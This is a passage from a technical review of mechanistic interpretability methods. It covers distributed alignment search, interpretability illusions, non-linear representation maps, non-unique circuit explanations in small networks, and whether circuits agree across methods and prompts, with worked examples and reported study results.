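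### What a low score can mean

Mueller and colleagues describe the carry results as being at chance for Gemma and as showing only "faint signs of success" for Llama. Averaging the scores across layers somewhat understates the methods' success, since a model may compute a carry in one layer and stop using it a few layers later. But even in its best layer, DAS reaches only 66% on Llama, not far above the 50% that copying whole answers would give.

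One explanation is that the hypothesized algorithm is wrong. People carry the one, but a language model may add in some other way, and Mueller and colleagues say these models may have no carry variable. Some of the difference between the two models is probably because Gemma splits numbers into digits and Llama doesn't.

The search may also have been in the wrong place. Mueller and colleagues looked at every layer but only at two tokens, the last of the prompt and the last of the second number.

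The method may instead be too weak. DAS can only find a variable encoded along linear directions, and other researchers have reported that language models represent numbers on a helix. Mueller and colleagues also did not search exhaustively for the best settings.

IIA alone can't distinguish these explanations. Running the same search on a model with a planted carry variable would help. If DAS failed on that model too, its 31% IIA on Gemma would be weak evidence about how Gemma adds.

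### A direction that works but isn't normally used

High scores can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can find a direction that changes the model's answer as intended even though the model does not normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. For input *x*, the hidden units are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is their weighted sum, with weights (0, 2, 1). Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first varies with the input but has a weight of 0, and the second is connected to the output but is always 0.

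Suppose we replace the value along the direction halfway between the first two units on an input of 1 with its value on an input of 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, but the intervention doesn't change the unit that carries the signal. It uses the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one.

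Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The heads that pass on the position of the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8, and Wang and colleagues had reported that the multilayer perceptron in layer 8 contributes little. DAS nevertheless found a direction inside that perceptron that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average. When Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction that can affect the perceptron's output, the reduction was 13.5%. Swapping all of the perceptron's activations instead increased the logit difference by 8%.

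By contrast, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, which means the model usually preferred the wrong name. Similarly removing the parts that the name movers can't read still left a reduction of 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that intervening on the residual stream is safer because all information at a token has to pass through it, so the intervention can't easily open a path around the normal one. MIB's searches mostly use the residual stream too, although those for IOI use the outputs of attention heads.

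Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that these directions are real facts about how the network represents information, not illusions. They also argue that the test for an illusion is faulty because it rejects even the third unit in the three-unit network. If one removes the part of that unit's direction that can't affect the output, swapping what is left from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

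This calculation depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues use the shortened version, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1. If the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The illusory direction then passes too, because this network has only one output and both reduce to the same direction. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test doesn't work on this example, though not quite for the reason they give. The test is more useful in GPT-2, where the perceptron's output has 768 dimensions.

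Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in GPT-2's perceptron has little effect. It flips the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with an IIA of about 85% in their own study of the Alpaca model, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. They also found directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed the model's answers to factual questions, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Those effects also disappeared when they removed the disconnected part.

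Much of the dispute is about the word "illusion". Both sides accept that the swap can send information along a path that ordinary inputs don't use. That may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model, but it matters to someone who wants to know how the model finds the answer by itself, and IIA can't show which path the effect took. Comparing the direction with the whole component is an easy way to get a warning sign. If swapping one direction has a large effect and swapping the whole component has none, the direction probably isn't what the model uses.

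### Maps that can match almost anything

DAS allows only straight directions. If models store some variables in more complicated ways, it seems natural to allow a more flexible map between activations and variables, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction forbids it. The most serious objection to the whole approach is that, with flexible enough maps, almost any network passes the test for almost any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this under five assumptions:

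1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

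The addition example shows how the proof works. By the second assumption, the activations on "17+25=" completely identify the input, so some map can read off the carry, put it in one slot, and keep everything else in the others. The intervention replaces the carry with the 0 from "30+47=", and the map must then turn this mixture back into activations. No real input produces the mixture, so the map can send it to any activations that make the model output 32, which exist by the third assumption. There are always enough spare activations to do this for every mixture without using any of them twice, because there are uncountably many possible activations and only countably many inputs.

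The model then passes every test, whether or not it ever carries a digit, because the map computes the algorithm and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into an answer.

The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that training could find it, and its fifth assumption excludes untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, using reversible neural networks as maps to test whether Pythia language models do IOI by first checking the order in which the names appear. The score compares only the two names, so guessing gives 50%. The maps reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

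The claim that almost any algorithm can be matched to a model's activations is less well supported in practice. On a task about whether pairs of vectors match, one proposed algorithm copies the first vector and uses it later. All the maps, including the non-linear ones, scored about 50% for this algorithm. Further tests by Sutter and colleagues suggest that their map was too small.

The same problem arose earlier with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read concepts from activations. Researchers worried that a powerful probe could learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. Interventions were supposed to solve this, but a powerful map raises the same worry. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

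The issue arose in practice in the 2025 shared task, where one team raised scores by adding non-linear steps to DAS. One version used a small multilayer perceptron, and a simpler one used only a fixed non-linear function. According to Arad and colleagues, the simpler version raised the average score on Llama from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 63% to 72% for its language. The perceptron version raised the score for the answer position in the color questions from 77% to 81%. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' result and say more checks are needed to confirm that the model uses these variables.

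Some evidence suggests that the gains don't come only from the map creating variables that aren't in the model. The perceptron version uses its perceptron only during training. It also does about as well as the simpler version, although a more flexible map should do better if it were creating variables. The simpler version did not help with the carry, scoring 53% against 54% for ordinary DAS. This evidence isn't conclusive, and the team did not submit a carry score for the perceptron version.

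### Limits on the map, unseen inputs and random networks

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested this by using interchange intervention training to plant one of two algorithms in a network. The algorithms, "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" and "*q* and (*p* or *r*)", always give the same answer. In the layer where they had planted the first algorithm, linear maps scored about 100% for it and 75% for the second. In a network with the second algorithm, linear maps scored about 100% for it and 65% for the first. Non-linear maps scored nearly 100% for both algorithms in both networks, so their scores did not show which one had been planted.

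This is strong evidence against unrestricted maps, but weaker evidence for linear ones, because the training had put each variable in its own set of units, where a linear map can easily find it. A naturally trained model may not separate its variables this way. In the Pythia experiments, the linear scores followed the model's progress on IOI much more closely than the non-linear scores did. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they can't justify it formally. However, the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned some of the task themselves.

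Another reply is to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to train it. In Sutter and colleagues' main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When they used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random network but still scored 100% on the trained network, where the linear map also did fairly well. This suggests that the map had memorized how the random network represents particular names, while the trained network represents the order of names in a way that carries over to new ones.

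How the test inputs differ from the training inputs matters. In the experiment with two equivalent algorithms, the test vectors were new but came from the same distribution as the training vectors, and the non-linear maps still matched both algorithms. Testing on new names doesn't rule out Makelov and colleagues' problem either, because their misleading direction still worked on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

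A random network is a useful negative control for both problems. Makelov and colleagues replaced the perceptron's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. This is good evidence that success there does not depend on anything the perceptron has learned. Mueller and colleagues' baselines for this track don't include a random model, which would be easy to add and would show how much of each score comes from the search.

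Even with this control, a flexible map could succeed on the trained network, fail on the random one, and still match the wrong algorithm, because a trained network contains much more usable information. Suppose a non-linear map reached 95% for the carry on Llama, including on sums with digits the map had not trained on, and failed on a random Llama. That would show that Llama's training had made the carry easy to compute from its activations. Showing that Llama adds by carrying would also require the same kind of map to score badly for other addition methods that give the same answers.

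## Small networks in which every explanation can be listed

An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Nobody can check this directly in a language model, because there are too many possible circuits to try, but in a tiny network a computer can test every one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0s and 1s. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found that the field's criteria don't single out one mechanism.

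### Circuit first or algorithm first

In these experiments, an explanation consists of a set of logic gates and a place in the network for each gate. Researchers can look for either the gates or the places first.

Wang and colleagues started with the circuit when they studied IOI. On XOR, starting with the circuit means finding every subset of the network that gives the right output on all four inputs, then reading each subset's units as logic gates. A reading is consistent if the units' activations translate into the same 0s and 1s the gates would produce. In one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or roughly 45,500 explanations.

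It may seem odd that one circuit can have several readings. Here is an invented circuit with two hidden units whose output is three times unit 1 minus four times unit 2:

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 (either order) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each unit has three possible values, so a reader has to choose a cutoff above which the unit counts as 1. With a low cutoff for unit 1 and a high one for unit 2, unit 1 computes "or", unit 2 computes "and", and the output is "or, but not and", which is XOR. With the cutoffs swapped, unit 1 computes "and", unit 2 computes "or", and the output is still "or, but not and". Both readings are correct on every input, but they differ on what each unit computes.

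The other approach, which MIB's second track uses, starts with the algorithm, here a sequence of gates, and uses interchange interventions to test whether the network matches it. This test is stricter. In the example, we can run the circuit on 0 and 0 but give unit 1 the value it has on 1 and 1. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0 = 6, which counts as 1 if anything above 0.5 does. If unit 1 represents "or", the algorithm also outputs 1. If it represents "and", the algorithm has "and" true and "or" false, so it outputs 0. Only the "or" reading passes, and it also passes every other swap.

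But interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the XOR network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

As the width of the networks increased from 2 units to 5, the number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to about 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Part of the increase arises because each extra connection doubles the number of subsets to try, so the count can rise even while the share that passes falls. Changing the length of training or adding noise did not remove the problem. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations but did not remove the problem either.

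### When two explanations conflict

A raw count may include explanations that differ only in wording. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a unit turns "or" into "neither" without changing the claim about the network. Explanations can also differ in how much detail they give. "It averages the marks" and "it adds up the marks and divides by how many there are" describe the same computation, and the second description contains the first.

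Two explanations are incompatible if no relabeling or regrouping of steps makes them agree. The two readings of the invented circuit are incompatible because unit 1 can't hold both "or" and "and" in the sense that interventions test. The algorithms "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" are also incompatible if each is supposed to be the whole mechanism, because they compute different intermediate values even though they always give the same answer. A practical test is to look for an intervention on which the two explanations predict different outputs. Méloux and colleagues report incompatible explanations surviving at every stage of their search, so differences in wording don't account for the result.

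In response to these results, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formally defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The definition only works at a fixed level of detail, because an interpretation can be as loose as "it computes the output from the input", which fits every network that does the task, or as detailed as a full copy of the weights, which fits only one network.

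A test based on the definition doesn't require anyone to write down the algorithm. It creates variants of two networks by altering components outside their circuits, then checks whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to the other network's. If they are no closer, the two networks probably share an interpretation, and the score is near 1.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. They used Gupta and colleagues' method to train 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. These results show good calibration, but only on planted models. For IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva made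 the variants by altering everything outside circuits that other researchers had already found, so the test depends on those circuits being correct.

### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to a network small enough to work through by hand. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal components, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output *Y* is 1 if *A* or *B* is 1. *Y* therefore always equals *X*, and either component alone would be enough to produce this result.

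The four possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty one. We test {A} by setting *B* to 0. *Y* then equals *A*, which equals *X*, so {A} is perfectly faithful. The same argument shows that {B} is perfectly faithful. {A, B} is also perfectly faithful, because it leaves nothing to ablate. Only the empty circuit fails, since it outputs 0 even when *X* is 1.

Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B}, the only circuit that contains the whole mechanism, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the two components alike can break the tie.

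Intervening on single components does better. The table gives the full network's output and the output each circuit predicts. A circuit that lacks a component predicts that setting that component has no effect.

| Intervention | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *X* | *X* | *X* | *X* |
| Set *A* to 0 | *X* | 0 | *X* | *X* |
| Set *A* to 1 | 1 | 1 | *X* | 1 |
| Set *B* to 0 | *X* | *X* | 0 | *X* |
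| Set *B* to 1 | 1 | *X* | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the full network in every row. Setting *A* to 1 amounts to an interchange intervention, because 1 is the value *A* takes when *X* is 1. Interchange intervention accuracy can therefore distinguish between explanations that faithfulness can't.

The second and fourth rows also show why it is risky to test components by removing them one at a time. Removing *A* or *B* alone changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) had already warned that interventions systematically miss such causes.

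The remedy worked here because it was obvious which components to set, but it can fail with more copies. Suppose four components, *A* to *D*, copy *X*, and *Y* is 1 if at least two of them are 1. If any one component is set to 0 or 1, the circuit {A, B, C}, which leaves out *D*, still has at least two components that follow *X*, so it outputs *X*, as does the full network. All four circuits of three components therefore pass every test that sets a single component. The omission shows up only if someone sets two components together. With *A* and *D* both set to 1, the full network always outputs 1, but {A, B, C} still predicts *X*. *Dead Salmons* concedes that in a large network, where a pathway may matter only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

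### An explanation as a statistical estimate

The broader proposal in *Dead Salmons* is to treat an explanation as an estimate, much like a drug's effect in a clinical trial. An explanation is a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as "what would the output be if *A* were 1?" Researchers should state which questions they want answered and how much weight each gets (μ), what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error (*D*). The error of an explanation *e* is then

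$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

where *q*(*N*) is the network's true answer to question *q*, and *S*<sub>e</sub>(*q*) is the answer according to *e*. With the five questions in the table weighted equally, and *D* equal to 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, {A} and {B} each have an error of 0.2 and {A, B} has an error of 0. If the only question is the first row, all three have an error of 0.

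The mechanism is identifiable, relative to these choices, if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error. Existing scores fit this scheme. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus the error when the questions are interchange interventions. As long as some allowed explanation is perfect, adding questions can rule out other perfect explanations but cannot create new ones. Allowing fewer explanations can also leave a single best one, but then its uniqueness is partly an assumption, and researchers should report it as one.

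*Dead Salmons* asks researchers to report three further things. One is the error that remains for the best explanation, because a large error suggests that the allowed explanations are of the wrong kind. Another is uncertainty, including the full set of tied explanations where there is a tie. The last is a null hypothesis, usually that the method would do just as well on a network with random weights. To test it, one runs the same method on *B* such networks and computes

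$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

This is sensible advice, and most of it is easy to follow. But comparison with a null hypothesis doesn't break ties. In the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} could both beat any number of random networks. Stating the set of questions helps with ties, but the framework can't determine which questions to choose. *Dead Salmons* acknowledges that a researcher could pick questions that favor a preferred explanation, and recommends only that the choice be public.

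Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reach a similar position from causal inference in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). They say that evidence picks out a class of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart, and compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but holding a magnet near them reveals the difference.

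### Whether non-uniqueness does any harm

One reply is that it doesn't matter which explanation is right if all the remaining ones make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues partly accept this. They say that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control a model, but that lacking one is a problem if the goal is to understand the model.

Even for control, the surviving explanations are interchangeable only if they predict the same effects of interventions. {A} and {B} make the same predictions for every ordinary input, but an engineer who believed {A} and disabled *A* to stop the behavior would find that nothing changed. XOR is also an unusually favorable case for this reply, because it has only four inputs and the researchers tested all of them. With a language model, they can test only a small sample, so two circuits may agree on the sample and differ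 elsewhere. The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits that were functionally interchangeable, while those in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not.

Stricter criteria sometimes leave a single explanation, as the two-pathway table shows. But in the XOR network, requiring perfect interchange intervention accuracy still left 159 matches, and *Dead Salmons* notes that many incompatible circuits remained even after selecting for both faithfulness and small size.

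"Smallest" is also an ambiguous criterion. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit may break if any one part is removed but still work if two parts are removed together. In the earlier example of a network with parts that add *x* and −*x*, removing either part ruins the answer but removing both has no effect, so an algorithm that prunes one part at a time would keep both.

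A more basic problem with adding criteria until one explanation is left is that the criteria may not select the true one. As shown earlier, even a reasonable criterion like the smallest-circuit rule can reject the complete answer. Criteria based on interventions are better justified than simplicity because they test what the network would do, while a preference for simplicity needs a separate argument.

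The last reply, that networks trained on XOR are too small and strange to represent language models, has some merit. A network with spare units and almost nothing to compute has room for duplicate circuits, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they gave networks more functions to learn. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small Boolean networks, likewise found more redundant circuits for simpler tasks. It also found more equivalent circuits in wider layers, and only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparse networks. Language models are much wider than these networks, which suggests more equivalent circuits, but they also have much more to learn, which suggests fewer. The toy results don't show which effect is stronger.

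Networks trained on tasks other than XOR can also have more than one valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues checked a network trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits. In small language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports non-overlapping sets of neurons that could each flip the model's answer in 17 of 28 cases. Two incompatible explanations that both pass the tests are enough to show that an explanation isn't unique, but showing that it is unique requires ruling out all the others. That is feasible for XOR but not for GPT-2, so failing to find a rival circuit in a language model is weak evidence that there isn't one.

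### Marking methods against one reference circuit

Listing every explanation matters most for benchmarks that treat a published circuit in a naturally trained model as the correct answer. A low score could mean that the method's circuit is wrong, or that it is a different circuit that passes the same tests as the published one. In the two-pathway network, a benchmark with {A} as its reference would give {B} no credit and would penalize {A, B} for including B.

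A high score is easier to interpret, because a method is unlikely to find a particular large circuit by chance. Close agreement therefore suggests that the method has found something real about the model. The agreement doesn't show that the reference is the whole mechanism, since the method and the people who found the reference may have missed the same backup pathway.

Planted models are better protected, because their training penalizes any effect on the output from components outside the circuit, but the protection depends on which interventions the training used. Suppose an experimenter plants a step in *A*, *B* and *C* of the four-copy network, and *D* happens to learn the same step. Swapping *A*, *B* and *C* together changes the output as the algorithm predicts, and swapping *D* alone changes nothing. The planted circuit therefore gets a perfect score on both of Gupta and colleagues'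 checks, but {*A*, *B*, *D*} would too.

Some circuits are still better than others. The empty circuit fails the criteria, and interventions rule out one of the two readings of the invented XOR circuit. Benchmarks could also handle ties better than most do now by running the same interventions on a new circuit and the reference before marking the new one wrong for being different. If the new circuit fails where the reference passes, the low mark is fair. If both pass, the benchmark should accept both or find an intervention on which their results differ. If only the new circuit passes, the reference needs correcting.

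## Agreement between methods, prompts and repeated runs

When researchers have no reference circuit reliable enough to compare results against, they often look for agreement between results. If two methods find the same circuit, or one method finds it again on new prompts, the result seems unlikely to be an accident. Agreement is weaker evidence when chance alone would produce much of the overlap, or when the methods tend to make the same mistakes.

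### Chance overlap and shared errors

Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a model has 10,000 connections and two circuits each contain a random 500 of them, or 5%. About 5% of the first circuit's connections, or 25, will also be in the second. Together the circuits contain 500 + 500 − 25 = 975 different connections, so the index is 25/975, or about 0.026. If each circuit instead contained a random 30% of the connections, the index would be about 0.18.

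A low index doesn't always mean disagreement, either. If one circuit has 10 connections and another contains the same 10 plus 990 more, their index is only 0.01.

Two methods can agree more often than chance and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes. For example, if 50 of 1,000 connections belong to the true circuit, a method that reports 80% of the true connections and 10% of the rest will report 40 true connections and 95 false ones, so 30% of its reported connections are correct. If a second method has the same error rates but its errors are unrelated to the first method's, both will report about 32 of the true connections and 9.5 of the false ones, so 77% of the connections they agree on are correct. If the second method always makes the same mistakes as the first, both will report the same 135 connections, and the figure stays at 30%.

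The methods that share a bias agree perfectly, with a Jaccard index of 1. The independent methods have an index of only 0.18, but their agreement is far stronger evidence that their results are correct.

Circuit finders could plausibly share biases. EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients and usually take their replacement signals from the same second prompts. In the network with two pathways that do the same job, every method that removes one component at a time would score both as unimportant. Averaging EAP variants in the MIB shared task brought no overall gain, and changing the faithfulness formula barely reduced the misrankings in Geng and colleagues' test. On planted networks, at least, researchers could check directly how often two methods make the same errors.

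### The disagreement problem

Researchers had already encountered this issue in feature attribution, which ranks the parts of an input by their influence on the output. In 2022 Krishna and others compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Krishna and others called this the disagreement problem.

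Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the disagreement comes from methods that compute different quantities, in which case it's usually a mistake to ask which one is correct. For example, suppose a model's output is 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. A method that measures how fast the output changes with each input gives *a* a score of 3 and *b* a score of 1. A method that measures how much each input adds compared with zero gives *a* a score of 3 and *b* a score of 5. The two methods rank the inputs in opposite orders, though each computes its own quantity correctly. If the second method compares *b* with a typical value of 4 instead of zero, the score for *b* drops to 1 and *a* ranks higher again.

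This defense doesn't apply to every disagreement. EAP estimates what exact patching measures, so if the two differ on the same prompts with the same replacements, EAP's estimate is inaccurate.

The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays. They compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning, using only images that all three networks classified correctly both times. InceptionV3 had the most stable maps with LayerCAM, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. DenseNet201 had the most stable maps with Grad-CAM++, at 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. The third network, ResNet50V2, was last with both methods. Fine-tuning changes the networks, so a low overlap could accurately reflect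 such a change. But because the ranking depended on the method, a claim that one network's explanations are more stable than another's is incomplete without the method used.

### Resampling the prompts

For circuits in language models, the simplest test of agreement is to rerun one method on slightly different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They create 100 new datasets by drawing from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others are left out, and run the whole circuit search on each. They apply EAP-IG and related methods to GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, using three tasks: IOI, year completion, and choosing between singular and plural verbs.

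They also tested paraphrased prompts, different replacement inputs, and settings such as whether to combine the prompts' scores by mean or median. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

Part of the variation comes from the prompts themselves rather than from EAP-IG's approximations. For IOI on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection on every prompt, and the effects differed widely between prompts. The gradient-based estimates added further noise.

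Large differences between prompts don't necessarily make a circuit unstable, because averaging over many prompts reduces their effect. Suppose a connection's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. Its average over 1,000 prompts then has a standard error of only about 0.016. If the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit is 0.05, a connection with a true average of 0.1 will be included almost every time, but one with a true average of 0.05 will be included only about half the time. Resampling therefore mostly changes which borderline connections are included, and a circuit with many of them can look unstable even if its strongest connections never change. Nikankin and colleagues found that some EAP-IG scores change sign between resampled datasets, which is consistent with this explanation.

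Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample and report how much their circuits vary. Resampling takes little compute with gradient-based methods and would at least identify the borderline connections.

### Prompts that use different mechanisms

The effects may also differ between prompts because the model actually processes those prompts differently. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first tested what happens when a dataset deliberately mixes two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to say what a given box contains. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and kept 5% of the connections.

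| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits fail on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as either single-task circuit. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So the mixed circuit looks like two mechanisms side by side, which can't be detected from its faithfulness. Repeating the search on new mixtures with the same proportions would presumably produce similar circuits, so checking stability wouldn't expose the problem either.

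Rai and colleagues then tested whether circuits transfer between variants of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. For example, on Qwen2.5, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

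Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Each circuit contains 5% of the connections, so the index expected by chance is 0.026. Even pairs that failed on each other's prompts had a median index about 17 times higher than that.

A circuit can fail to transfer even if the two variants share most of their computation, because a search with a fixed budget of 5% has to leave out connections that matter only for the other variant. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven two-way failures as their strongest evidence. When they grouped prompts by which connections scored highly, without using the variant labels, the groups largely separated the two variants in all seven cases. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently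 more distinct than circuits from random splits.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Circuits with little overlap could still do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) concludes that circuits that look different can be functionally interchangeable, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) concludes that the circuits in its own experiment are not.

The June study uses a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands, grouped by frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of the bands. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

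In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and pairs from different bands averaged 0.366, compared with about 0.014 expected by chance. Rerunning the search on new prompts from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and almost as much, 73 points, on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by one point. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

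The researchers also made interchange interventions on the intact models, replacing activations from one prompt with activations from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts were in the same band. This is good evidence that each of these models represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but not that any two circuits are equivalent, because the test doesn't use the circuits.

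As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token: copy from the prompt, or answer from a memorized table. In six networks, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on multilayer perceptrons. The circuits found by the same search did not transfer between the rules, so the test can detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this different.

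The circuits themselves are still not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on common words were correct on 72% of prompts with rare words, while circuits found on rare words averaged about 83% on their own prompts. The circuits for common words are smaller and seem to leave out connections needed for rare words.

*Explanation Multiplicity* tests whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about one model. It uses the IOI task on GPT-2 small and varies the search objective, the ablation, the replacement prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option comes from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement like those a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement says whether the circuit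 involves few or many components and whether they are mostly in early, middle or late layers.

Two randomly chosen analyses reached different conclusions 73% of the time. The most common conclusion, reached by 41% of analyses, was that the behavior depends on many components, mostly in early layers. Another 28% concluded that it depends on a few components, mostly in late layers. Using the same evaluation metric lowered the disagreement to 59%, while using the same sample of prompts lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Resampling the prompts may change individual connections without changing such a coarse conclusion.

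Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Disagreement fell to 27% when only circuits of equal size were compared, and only on what they imply about layers. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38%, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. Even so, analysts would still contradict each other in more than a quarter of cases.

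The study also reports a median Jaccard index of 0.04 and calls the circuits nearly disjoint, but differences in circuit size also lower this figure. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can't have an index above 0.001, even if the large one contains the small one. About 47% of all pairs differ so much in size that their index could not exceed 0.04, based on the published counts of circuits of each size.

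### Can both studies be right?

The August study's main argument against interchangeability uses Cohen's kappa, calculated from whether each circuit gets each prompt right or wrong. Kappa measures how much more often two circuits give the same result than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The June study also reports kappa in an appendix.

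| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and sample of prompts | Seven analytic choices |
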